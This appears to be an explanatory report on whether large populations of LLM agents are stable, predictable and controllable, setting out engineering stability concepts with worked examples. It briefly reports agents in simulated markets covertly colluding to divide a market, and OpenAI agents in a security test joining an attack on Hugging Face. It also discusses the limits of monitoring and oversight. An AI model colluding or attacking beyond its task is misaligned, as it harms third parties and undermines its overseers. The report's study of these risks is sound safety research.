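# Predicting and controlling large open-ended systems of AI agents: what a stability analysis would require

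## What is a large open-ended system of AI agents?

A large open-ended system of AI agents consists of many AI programs, often thousands, that act without a person at each step, affect one another, and have no fixed task or end point. Most of these programs run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and produces text in reply. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as rare and mostly confined to tightly controlled settings. By the autumn of 2026, two AI companies had each reported running ten thousand or more agents at once. Researchers don't yet know whether anyone can predict or steer what such a system will do, and some think the way to start is to ask whether it is stable, as engineers do with bridges and power grids.

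### What an agent is, and how agents affect one another

In this report, an AI agent is a language model run in a loop with memory and tools, so that it can act and respond without a person at each step. A language model by itself only returns text in response to text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a second piece of software, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in their university textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness writes the prompt, passes it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply calls for an action, such as searching the web or running code, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model for the next step. The loop continues until the task is complete. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear what separates an agent from other AI systems, and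 they reserve the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed cases.

A trained model is cheap to copy, so one model can drive any number of agents. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the huge cost of training over millions of them. Unlike any crowd of people, ten thousand agents may therefore be copies of one model that differ only in their instructions and in what they have read since they started.

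Agents influence one another through three channels, the most obvious of which is messages. An agent sends a request, gets a reply, asks for clarification and uses the answer to choose its next step. An experimental feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets a team of agents message each other directly and work from a shared task list, according to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra* (2026).

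That task list belongs to the second channel, the shared environment. One agent can edit a file that another opens an hour later and acts on, without either messaging the other. Markets work in much the same way, because each agent sees the others' listings before it makes an offer. In Project Deal, a trial that Anthropic made public in April 2026, 69 employees each received an agent to trade their used belongings, from snowboards to ping-pong balls. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told the agent what to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack channels without checking back with the employees. Exame reports that they closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and that the employees then exchanged the goods.

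Memory is the third channel and the easiest to overlook. An agent's memory is currently mostly text, which the harness stores in files and inserts in pieces into the model's context (the text it reads before responding) when they seem relevant, as Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes. Something that another agent wrote can end up in those files and may influence the agent days after the original exchange. If several agents share the files, one bad entry can reach all of them.

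A population is a set of AI agents that affect one another through any of these channels. The word "swarm", common in the press since the summer of 2026, is narrower. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines it as a group of AIs working together towards a shared goal. The agents in a population need not share a goal, and those in Project Deal were bargaining against each other.

### From a team to an open-ended population

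Systems of AI agents range from teams to open-ended systems. In a team, somebody assigns the roles, sets the task and decides who belongs, and the work stops when the task is complete. An open-ended system has no fixed task or end point, and its agents can create new goals, artefacts, rules or members. Most real systems fall somewhere in between.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on a single problem in AI safety research. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted findings to a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap that defined the task, in 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents had a good deal of freedom in how they worked, but the system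 was close to the team end because its membership and problem were fixed and progress was measured by a score.

OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 involved about a thousand times as many agents but was hardly more open. The problem, a famous one in mathematics, is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided the agents into groups, allowed them to communicate only within their own group, and gave different groups different versions of the question. Once a related problem had been solved, the staff moved agents over from other work. They replaced the underlying model with a further-trained version partway through, and they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. People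 therefore made the changes to both the membership and the model during the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The task also had a definite end, a proof that software could check line by line.

Project Deal was much smaller but more open in one respect, because its agents had no common goal. Anthropic fixed the membership and the rules, but bargaining determined which objects were traded and at what price. The simulated worlds that researchers leave running with no set task are more open still, as was the July 2026 episode in which about 700 OpenAI agents, placed in a security test, joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

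Size and openness are separate properties, and systems also differ in who instructs the agents and who supplies their models. Pathways AI sorts swarms by how many agents make the high-level decisions, how many users give instructions, and how many companies supply the models. One organisation controlled the Navier–Stokes group and supplied its model. In Project Deal, 69 people gave instructions, but one company supplied the models. Pathways AI expects much more complicated behaviour once agents from competing companies mix, which it considers likely in the near future.

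### Training agents to work with other agents

Until recently, people designed by hand how agents would cooperate. The newsletter Understanding AI cites a slide from OpenAI's 2025 developer conference that emphasized fixed architecture and formal hierarchy. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for programs that play poker and Diplomacy, had long thought that the field relied on methods that needed too much human guidance and would not scale.

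OpenAI has since moved part of the work into training. Brown said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. But OpenAI writes in its account of the July incident that its agents are meant to be isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. For some fraction of samples, it turns on "multi-agent" features, which let a model delegate work to other agents that can then communicate.

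Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. According to Understanding AI, the newer models create their own structure to suit the task.

This may have contributed little to the mathematics. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," Brown said of the Navier–Stokes result, which he credited mainly to a very powerful model. His estimate is an informed opinion, not a measurement. He also had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that comparison because running thousands of agents costs so much. The training still matters here because a model that has learned to use its peers' messages is presumably more responsive to both the good ideas and the mistakes in them.

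### What "emergent" means

In this report, an emergent property is a property of the population that nobody instructed any agent to produce. This is narrower than the usage in news reports, where "emergent" often means little more than "surprising".

Hammond and colleagues show the idea in a small experiment with only two agents. They took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and further trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The specially trained pair failed to leave a clear path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without that training. Each model followed a rule that works well among drivers who share it, and neither was told to block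 an ambulance, so the blockage came from combining the two.

The experimenters chose two conventions that clash, so the failure rate doesn't show how often such failures occur on their own. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result. An emergent property can therefore be predictable, even though no one could find it by looking at a single agent's instructions. Hammond and colleagues also discuss a stronger possibility, which they call emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or capabilities that cannot be ascribed to any individual member.

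OpenAI's training makes it slightly harder to say which behaviour is emergent. If a company trains its models to cooperate, their cooperation is not itself emergent, but a particular division of labour that the agents settle on among themselves still can be.

### How large the systems are

The two largest figures for working systems come from the companies that run them. OpenAI says the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents". They reached their result about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents spent far more effort on working than on talking to each other. A group of nearly 100 agents had settled the related problem in about 50 hours.

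Anthropic's figure is larger but harder to interpret. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives "over 30,000". The company counted more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly 45 an hour for each agent if 30,000 were running all month. The figure of 30,000 includes every running agent, whether or not it influences others, so the agents could form one population or thousands of small ones.

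Consumer products lag well behind. OpenAI's personal assistants, called Dots, have no dedicated way to talk to each other. According to Exame, Samir Ahmed, the technical lead for Dots, said on 1 December 2026 that the company wanted to add one but was not actively working on it.

Simulations are far larger. Their agents stand in for people in a software world, where they post, vote or look for jobs, and their actions have no effect outside it. RecAgent simulated 1,000 users of a website, according to *YuLan-OneSim* (2025). *GenSim* (2024) was built to support up to 100,000 agents because results from small samples fluctuated so much from run to run that others could hardly reproduce them. *OASIS* (2024) simulates social media with up to a million agents.

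Simulating many agents takes a lot of computing time, so reported agent counts need careful interpretation. They may refer to stored profiles, agents of any kind, or only agents that run on a full language model. A single round with 100,000 agents took GenSim 15,492 seconds (more than four hours) in a simulated job market and 3,024 seconds in a simpler recommendation scenario. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reaches one billion by combining full language models with distilled surrogates, which imitate those models using less computing time. Another simulator, SocioVerse, holds profiles of 10 million people but, according to *YuLan-OneSim*, runs thousands of agents at a time.

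Researchers can rerun a simulation from the beginning with one thing changed, as often as their resources allow, and see what difference it makes. A company with a live system usually has only one history and nothing to compare it with. OpenAI, for example, never made the thousand-agent run that would have provided a comparison. But a simulated social media user can take only a few actions, so results from a million of them may not hold for agents that can write and run code.

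### Four properties to ask about

Four engineering terms cover most of what one would want to know about a population of agents. The population is stable if the effects of a small disturbance, such as one agent's error, stay small or die out. It is predictable for a given outcome and time span if people can forecast that outcome from what they can measure beforehand. It is controllable if its operators can bring it to the condition they choose with the means they have, such as instructions, rules or access rights. It is observable if people can work out its condition from the records.

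A population can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, if the agents always developed the same bad habit no matter what anyone told them, the outcome would be stable and easy to forecast, but nobody could control it.

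## Why might such a system need a stability analysis?

A stability analysis works out whether the effects of a small disturbance die out, stay small or grow. The argument that large populations of AI agents need one has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A population of safe agents can still be unsafe.
2. Feedback between agents can amplify small differences.
3. With thousands of agents, nobody can inspect enough cases to cover the possible interactions.
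4. Only an analysis of the dynamics, meaning how the population changes from one moment to the next, can show which disturbances matter.
5. Therefore, without such an analysis, people can neither understand nor control the population.

Different researchers defend different parts of this argument. The first three premises have good support, at least in a modest form, but the conclusion is stronger than the premises justify.

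### Safe agents, unsafe population

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) state the first premise most directly: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, their guide for companies from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covers only agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. In one of its examples, a personnel agent that processes a new employee has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up the payroll.

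Even in this orderly setting, they find six ways the group can fail. For instance, agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input, and agents meant to check each other's work can instead reinforce each other's errors. Most of these failures require only the ordinary unreliability of language models, not deception or bad intent.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make the same claim mathematically: safety is not compositional, so proofs that each agent is safe do not prove that the group is safe. For example, suppose one agent can write programs but not run them, while another runs any program it finds in a shared folder. The first can do no harm alone, and neither can the second as long as the folder holds only harmless programs. Together, they can run any program the first agent writes, including a harmful one.

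There is also some experimental evidence. The position paper *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites simulated markets in which competing agents covertly divided the market among themselves, although nobody had told them to and they had not explicitly coordinated. All this evidence shows that testing agents one at a time is not enough, though it doesn't show how often safe agents form an unsafe group.

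### How feedback amplifies small differences

Hammond and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. These quantities are the agents' actions and the state of their environment, as well as the agents' strategies if they can learn. Most agents built on language models fall between learning and non-learning agents, because the model stays fixed while the agent's memory grows.

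A feedback loop arises when a system's output becomes part of its input. For example, an agent posts a message, others react, and their reactions change what the first agent does next. Such a loop can shrink an error or amplify it, and a small difference in the strength of the feedback can determine which. After 50 rounds, an error that is multiplied by 0.9 each round falls to less than 1% of its original size, while one that is multiplied by 1.1 grows to about 117 times its original size.

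The best-known example involving software agents is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, as high-frequency trading programs bought and sold far faster than people could follow. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found these programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The crash therefore supports the claim that fast agents can make a disturbance worse, but it is weaker evidence that they can start one.

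Similarity between agents may be as important as speed. If many traders respond to the same signal in the same way, they all sell at once. Hammond and colleagues warn that this problem could get much worse if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of agents that seem different.

Feedback can also prevent a group from settling down. One standard learning method, Q-learning, is guaranteed under modest conditions to find the best strategy when a single agent uses it. When several agents with partly conflicting interests use it at the same time, each keeps changing its strategy in response to the others, and they can cycle through the same strategies forever. Something similar happens in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists designed these auctions so that bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but automated bidders that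 keep adjusting to one another may never settle on those bids.

In the extreme case the system is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course of events. Theoretical work that Hammond and colleagues cite found that chaos can become the norm as the number of learning agents grows. But most of that work concerns small, abstract games with simple learning rules, and in 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems. They gave only a few examples with modern models. In one, the researcher Stanislav Fort connected GPT-4V, which can describe images, and DALL-E 3, which draws them, in a loop. Whether the results stayed stable depended on the starting input.

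The premise is only that feedback can amplify small differences, and that is well supported. Experiments are needed to determine whether it usually does so among agents built on language models.

### Why inspection cannot cover the possible interactions

Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, and that count leaves out the order in which things happen. Hu and colleagues note that two agents who plan together may arrive at a different strategy depending on who proposes first, even if everything else is the same.

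Even reading the record of what happened is hard. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project would need 312 days without sleep to read them all. Hu and colleagues consider purely human checking impractical for large systems. They also doubt that AI reviewers solve the problem, because a reviewer built on a language model is prone to the same biases as the agents it reviews.

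Franco and Gershenson prove a version of the third premise for a single agent. In their model, an agent's context is a list of at most *L* numbers, each between 0 and *B*. An inspector can present any context to the agent and see what it would do next, but cannot look inside it. To be certain that any possible agent is safe, the inspector needs at least

(*B* + 1)<sup>*L*</sup> + *L* − 1

checks. With only 20 entries and ten possible values for each, that is about 10<sup>20</sup> checks, or more than 3,000 years of work at a billion checks per second.

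The proof uses an agent that visits every possible full-length context before repeating one. If the inspector skips even one of these contexts, someone could build a second agent that runs a dangerous program there but behaves identically everywhere else. The inspector could not tell the two agents apart, because both would give the same answers to its tests. Reading the agent's code and weights doesn't help in the worst case, because the problem then belongs to a class for which computer scientists believe no efficient general method exists.

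The result is stronger when memory and running time are unlimited. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if it finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires knowing whether the harmless program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine this for every program.

These are worst-case results about agents designed to be difficult. They rule out a method that works for every agent, but a particular agent may still be easy to check. Engineers also rarely need certainty. If a system failed in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent runs would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Three hundred independent runs without a failure are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, no matter how many possible interactions remain unexamined.

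This kind of evidence applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and Franco and Gershenson point out that it offers no protection against an attacker who searches for the rare input that causes harm. For a population, each of the 300 runs must also be a complete new run with all the agents, which takes a lot of compute when there are 10,000. And if the agents keep changing the rules and the membership, last month's runs may be poor predictors of next month's behavior.

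### Is an analysis of the dynamics the only way?

Control engineers have a method for proving stability without checking cases one by one. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a language model's errors as a disturbance that enters the system from outside. It then draws on a property called input-to-state stability, which means that if the disturbance never exceeds a certain size, the state of the system stays within limits that depend on that size. A proof of this property covers every disturbance up to the stated size, including those nobody has thought of, which no number of test runs can do.

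But someone has to specify the size of the error. A temperature sensor might be off by half a degree, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how far a misleading paragraph is from a correct one. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) derives a stability condition for an agent in a feedback loop and acknowledges that its assumptions may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions. A system that meets the condition is stable, but one that fails it may be stable too. The condition also covers only one agent. With several agents, it may depend on quantities that different agents control, which makes it difficult for anyone to certify the whole system.

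Hu and colleagues also want guarantees, in the form of formal verification and provable bounds on error, but they do not single out stability. One such bound would limit "knowledge drift", the gradual departure of agents' reasoning from the facts over a long exchange. They concede that verifying an entire system is impractical, because language models are huge and partly random and the interactions keep changing. They point to a more manageable alternative, a debate procedure in which AI systems argue against each other and a simple checker examines only a few critical steps.

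Controlled experiments are an alternative to all of these proofs. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose building small populations of agents in which a suspected problem appears, then changing one condition at a time, such as who can see whose messages, whether agents act in turn or all at once, or how much each agent remembers. If the problem disappears when agents can no longer see each other's choices, visibility is probably part of the cause. In one such study, they placed agents in a simulated news feed to find out whether the number of likes or an item's position led the agents to herd towards the same stories.

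People design the rules by which agents communicate, so they can replace rules that cause trouble without retraining any model.

Experiments like these can identify disturbances that matter, so the fourth premise is false if "analysis" means a mathematical proof. It is more plausible if "analysis" also includes experiments that disturb a population and measure what follows. An experiment gives information about the disturbances someone tried, while a proof covers a whole class of them if its assumptions hold.

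### Four counterexamples to the conclusion

A system can be controllable even if it is unstable and nobody has analysed its stability. A broom balanced upright on the palm of a hand is unstable, since any tilt grows until it falls, yet a child who knows no equations can keep it up by moving the hand. The conclusion that people can neither understand nor control a population without a stability analysis rests on confusing an unstable system with one whose stability nobody has analysed.

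The child has to react quickly. For a weight at the top of a light stick of length *l*, a small tilt soon grows in proportion to e<sup>*t*√(*g*/*l*)</sup>, where *t* is time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a stick one metre long, the tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds, and a person can just about keep up. With a stick the length of a pencil, the tilt doubles in less than a tenth of a second, and hardly anyone can balance it. Similarly, people can control an unstable population of agents if they notice trouble and respond before it has grown too far, which the human traders of 2010 could not do.

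Automatic safeguards can make up for some of that slowness. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, whenever a system's behaviour crosses certain thresholds. Trading was halted for a time in 2010. Neither measure requires a complete theory of the market, but choosing a sensible threshold requires some idea of how quickly trouble spreads.

Weather is the second counterexample. It is chaotic, and forecasts for a particular day lose most of their value after about two weeks, but anyone can predict that next July in Rome will be warmer than next January. The same is true of a one-line rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If two copies start at 0.3 and 0.3000001, the gap between them doubles on average at each step, and after about two dozen steps their values are effectively unrelated. Yet from almost any starting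 point, half the values in the long run fall below 0.5 and about a fifth fall below 0.1. Similarly, an operator might be able to forecast what share of tasks a population of agents will get wrong, but not which ones.

The averages in this example settle down because the equation never changes. But in an open-ended system, the agents can create new rules and bring in new members, so there may be no fixed long-run average to forecast. Climate scientists face a mild version of this problem, because they must estimate how greenhouse gas levels will change before they can project temperatures.

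The other two counterexamples concern stable systems. A population of agents might return to the same division of labour after every disturbance even though its operators don't know why the agents chose it. A population might also be stable in a harmful state, and stability is good only when somebody wants the state. If the agents that divided up a market went back to their arrangement every time one of them broke it, the arrangement would count as highly stable in a stability analysis.

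Operators who have not studied how disturbances spread through a population of agents cannot tell in advance which disturbances will stay small, so they cannot guarantee that the population will remain within safe limits under new conditions. They may still be able to understand and control it by other means. The lack of a guarantee matters most when problems can develop faster than the people monitoring them can respond and the damage is hard to undo. Where mistakes develop slowly and do little harm, operators can correct them as they arise, and a formal analysis may not be worth the effort.

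### Simulated societies and deployed systems

Some researchers do not want their agents to be predictable. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, a paper on simulating human societies with language models, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) call unpredictability "a feature to be embraced". Most current simulations give the agents fixed tasks and a fixed environment. The researchers argue that this leaves out much of what makes societies interesting, such as coalitions forming, institutions breaking down and cultures drifting apart. They would judge agents partly on their ability to invent new tasks and ways of communicating, rather than on how well they perform a task set in advance.

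Chen and colleagues have a point about simulations meant for discovery, since a simulation that could produce only what its designers expected would reveal little. If a simulated society collapses, nobody is hurt, and the researchers can restart it. Chen and colleagues are also less opposed to stability than the slogan suggests. They list balancing stability and diversity among the field's main difficulties, and they want continuous safety monitoring built into these systems.

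When a simulated society does something surprising, researchers need to know whether the result is stable, meaning that it would happen again in a fresh run with slightly different starting conditions. If it wouldn't, it may be an accident of that one run. The question matters more if governments use such simulations to choose policies, which Chen and colleagues expect to happen increasingly often.

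Others in AI safety accept that large populations of agents are dangerous but doubt that anyone needs to understand them in detail. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and large groups of agents may behave in similarly regular ways. On this view, researchers should run large experiments on populations of AI agents and look for patterns that persist when the details change. They could vary how transparent the agents are to one another, whether they can make binding commitments, or how the group is governed, and then measure how well the group as a whole fares. Patterns that persist would suggest which statements are worth trying to prove in simpler models. Armies have used war games in a similar way for more than a century, and epidemiologists use simulated outbreaks.

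Experiments on these systems are difficult in practice. Computing costs limit researchers to a small sample of the possible starting conditions, and someone has to interpret the results. Short laboratory runs may not generalise to years of use in the world. Making the experiments more realistic, for instance by giving agents internet access, also makes them more dangerous. These systems may even be too chaotic for useful patterns to emerge, though it's hard to know without trying.

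Pierucci and colleagues make the more basic objection that observing a regularity in a population does not reveal which local conditions produce it, or therefore how to change it. Suppose agents reliably converge on a false belief. They might do so because they are copies of one model, see popular messages first, or all act at the same moment, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Knowing the regularity may be enough for forecasting, at least while the conditions that produce it last, but control usually requires knowing something about the cause.

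The search for regularities is also, in effect, a study of stability. A robust pattern is one that survives a range of disturbances, and the only way to support a claim of robustness is to disturb the population and check whether the pattern persists. Supporters of this approach reject the need to begin with a proof or a full account of every agent.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind. Chen and colleagues write about simulations, where surprises are part of the purpose. Reid and colleagues write about agents that grant access and run payrolls, where a surprise can leave employees unpaid. The proposal for large experiments lies between the two, since it uses simulated populations to learn about real deployments. But experiments can also affect real systems, as when the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a security test.

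## What would it mean for a population of agents to be stable?

Stability has several exact definitions, and a population of agents can meet one and fail another. Each definition requires a state, a rule that turns the present state into the next one, and a way to measure the distance between two states. Engineers who study a bridge usually have all three before they begin, but choosing them is much of the work in studying AI agents.

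### The state of a population

Let *x*<sub>*t*</sub> stand for the state of the population after *t* rounds, where a round might be one message from every agent or an hour of work. The rule *f* gives the next state:

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For a single language model, that is the text in its context. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) describes this state as a window of "hidden states", the long lists of numbers that the model converts each token into. At every step the model adds a list for the newest token and drops the oldest list.

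*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent has to keep track of earlier steps and can draw on retrieved documents and outside tools. All of these add to the agent's state. The state of a population includes every agent's context and memory files, the shared files, and any unread messages. If 10,000 agents each have 100,000 tokens in context, the contexts alone hold a billion tokens. If the agents can search the web, the web is part of the state too, so in practice an analyst has to set a boundary and treat everything outside it as a disturbance.

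The distance between two such states is also hard to measure. "Delete the file" and "Do not delete the file" differ by two words but have opposite meanings. Jaca and colleagues write that there is no canonical distance between meanings, and they use several measures to check that their results don't depend on the choice of measure.

A coarse summary, such as the share of agents that hold a certain belief or the share of tasks that go wrong, avoids both problems. The difference between values like 0.51 and 0.49 is easy to measure, and the summary is often what the operators care about anyway.

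A summary of a population can leave out something that matters. Suppose that 51% of the agents in each of two populations believe a false rumour, but in one population a shared file that everyone will read tomorrow also contains the rumour. A summary that records only the share of believers is the same for both populations, though they will probably develop differently. Researchers can test a summary by starting several populations that match on it but differ in other details. If the populations then develop differently, the summary needs another variable.

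Whether a population is stable also depends on which property we measure. After someone changes one word in one message, the agents' texts may never again match those of an undisturbed run, even if their error rate returns to its old level within a few rounds. The population is then stable in its error rate but not in its texts, so a claim of stability means little until someone specifies the property.

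### Fixed points and what happens near them

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged:

*x*\* = *f*(*x*\*)

A population of agents is at a fixed point when the quantities the analyst tracks, such as the error rate, stay the same, even if the agents are finishing a thousand tasks an hour. Because the output of language models is partly random, the error rate will fluctuate slightly, so the fixed point is a steady average.

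The standard definitions of stability go back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, present them for engineers. A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if

for every *ε* > 0 there is a *δ* > 0 such that |*x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*\*| < *δ* implies |*x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *x*\*| < *ε* for all *t* ≥ 0.

In plain words, an operator can set any limit *ε* on how far the system may stray, however tight, and a small enough initial disturbance *δ* will keep it within that limit forever. The fixed point is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and nearby states also return to it:

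*x*<sub>*t*</sub> → *x*\* as *t* → ∞, for every *x*<sub>0</sub> close enough to *x*\*.

If no agent ever copies or corrects an error in a shared file, the error never grows, which is enough for Lyapunov stability. But it also never goes away, so the population is not asymptotically stable.

A system can always return to its fixed point without being Lyapunov stable. Dahleh and colleagues give an example in which almost every path ends at the same point on a circle. Paths that start just before the point move straight into it, but paths that start just past it first travel all the way round the circle, however small the initial displacement. A population of agents would behave like this if a trivial error led them to abandon a project and rebuild it from scratch before returning to normal, and an operator who checked only the final state would not notice.

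### Attractors and basins

Some systems settle into a repeating cycle, or a more complicated set of states, instead of a single point. Mathematicians call such a set an attractor, though they disagree about the details. In the definition that John Milnor proposed in 1985, a closed set *A* is an attractor if a randomly chosen starting state has some positive chance of ending up in *A*, and if no smaller closed set attracts essentially the same starting states. Those starting states form its basin of attraction:

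*B*(*A*) = {*x*<sub>0</sub> : *x*<sub>*t*</sub> approaches *A* as *t* → ∞}

The word "attractor" only describes where typical paths go and doesn't imply a force. According to a footnote in *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of lecture notes on dynamical systems, a group of evolutionary biologists objected strongly to the term because it suggested to them that some agency steers evolution.

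One of the mathematical examples in those notes also happens to describe a simple population of agents:

*f*(*x*) = *x*²(3 − 2*x*)

Suppose that in every round each agent in a very large population asks three others, chosen at random, and adopts the majority's answer. If a share *x* of the agents answer "yes", the chance that at least two of the three do is 3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³, which is also the share that will answer "yes" in the next round. This formula has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. Unanimous "no" and unanimous "yes" are both asymptotically stable, whichever answer is correct, and ½ is the tipping point between their basins of attraction. After 12 rounds, more than 99.9% of agents answer "yes" if 51% did at the start, and fewer than 0.1% do if 49% did.

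### When the rules change

So far the disturbance has been to the state, while the rule has stayed the same. Structural stability concerns changes to the rule itself. A rule *f* is structurally stable if every rule *g* that is close enough to it, in both its values and its slopes, produces the same pattern of paths. Formally, there is a continuous relabelling *h* of the states, with a continuous inverse, such that

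*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) for every state *x*.

Fixed points can move a little when the rule changes from *f* to *g*, but none must appear, vanish or switch between stable and unstable. For AI agents, the change might be a revised prompt, a new tool or a new model version, such as the one OpenAI introduced partway through its Navier–Stokes project. In an open-ended system, the agents themselves may change the rules.

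*Attraction and Repulsion* includes an example of a fragile rule, *g*(*x*) = 2*x*² − *x*³. If the system starts at 1.2, it settles at 1. Multiplying the rule by 0.9 removes the fixed point at 1, so the system slides to 0 instead. Any reduction, however slight, has this effect, but a smaller one takes longer. With a reduction of 0.1%, the system would stay near 1 for dozens of rounds before it fell, and an observer who stopped watching too early would conclude that it had settled.

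More reassuringly, the notes also prove that a small enough change to the rule cannot make a bounded attracting set disappear or become much larger, although it can make the set much smaller. In the fragile example, the attracting set is the whole interval from 0 to 1 under the original rule, but only the point 0 under the altered rule. An operator could correctly predict that the system would stay between 0 and 1 without knowing which end it would approach, and that difference might matter a great deal to them.

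Full structural stability is probably too strict a requirement for a large system. Mathematicians have found systems with several variables that no small adjustment can make structurally stable. A more practical requirement would be that one chosen behaviour, such as an error rate below 2%, persists under a specified range of rule changes.

### A linear example

Close to a fixed point, a smooth rule behaves almost like a linear one, which makes the effect of a small disturbance easy to calculate. Let *x*<sub>*i*</sub> be agent *i*'s deviation from normal. In each round, the agent keeps 0.5 of its own deviation and adds 0.05 of each neighbour's, where its neighbours are the agents whose messages it reads:

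*x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = 0.5 *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + 0.05 Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*)

If every agent has *k* neighbours and all the agents share the same deviation, each round multiplies it by

0.5 + 0.05*k*.

With 5 neighbours the factor is 0.75, and a deviation of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00003 after 20 rounds. With 12 neighbours it is 1.10, and the same deviation grows to about 0.067. Deviations grow whenever there are more than 10 neighbours. The agents are identical in both cases, and any of them tested alone would halve its deviation every round.

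Watching only the agent where a disturbance began can also be misleading. Suppose that the links run both ways, each agent has 12 neighbours, and one agent has a deviation of 1 while the rest have none. After one round, that agent's deviation has fallen to 0.5, but each of its neighbours now has a deviation of 0.05, so the total has risen to 1.1.

Any linear system of this kind can be written as *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *Ax*<sub>*t*</sub>, where *A* is the matrix of coefficients. Dahleh and colleagues show that the system is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of *A* is smaller than 1 in size. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies one particular pattern of deviations, so some patterns can grow while others shrink. If 13 agents all read one another's messages, a deviation they share is multiplied by 1.10 each round, while any differences between them are multiplied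 by 0.45. The agents agree more closely as they all drift away from the right value, so growing agreement does not show that the system is stable.

Deviations in a stable system can grow before they shrink. Suppose that in each round, agent A's new deviation is half its previous one plus five times agent B's previous deviation, while B's deviation halves. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so both agents eventually return to normal. But a deviation of 0.01 in B becomes a deviation of 0.05 in A one round later. To keep every deviation below 0.05, the operator would have to keep the initial disturbance below 0.01.

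Averaging the neighbours' deviations removes the dependence on their number. If each agent adds *b* times the average, the rule becomes

*x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = 0.5 *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + (*b*/*k*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*)

and the factor for a shared deviation is 0.5 + *b*, whatever the value of *k*. With *b* = 0.25, the deviation shrinks by 0.75 a round whether an agent has 5 neighbours or 5,000. With *b* = 0.6, it grows by 1.10 just as reliably, so averaging doesn't guarantee stability. Whether a language model that reads twelve messages adds up their influence, averages it or does something in between is a question for experiments.

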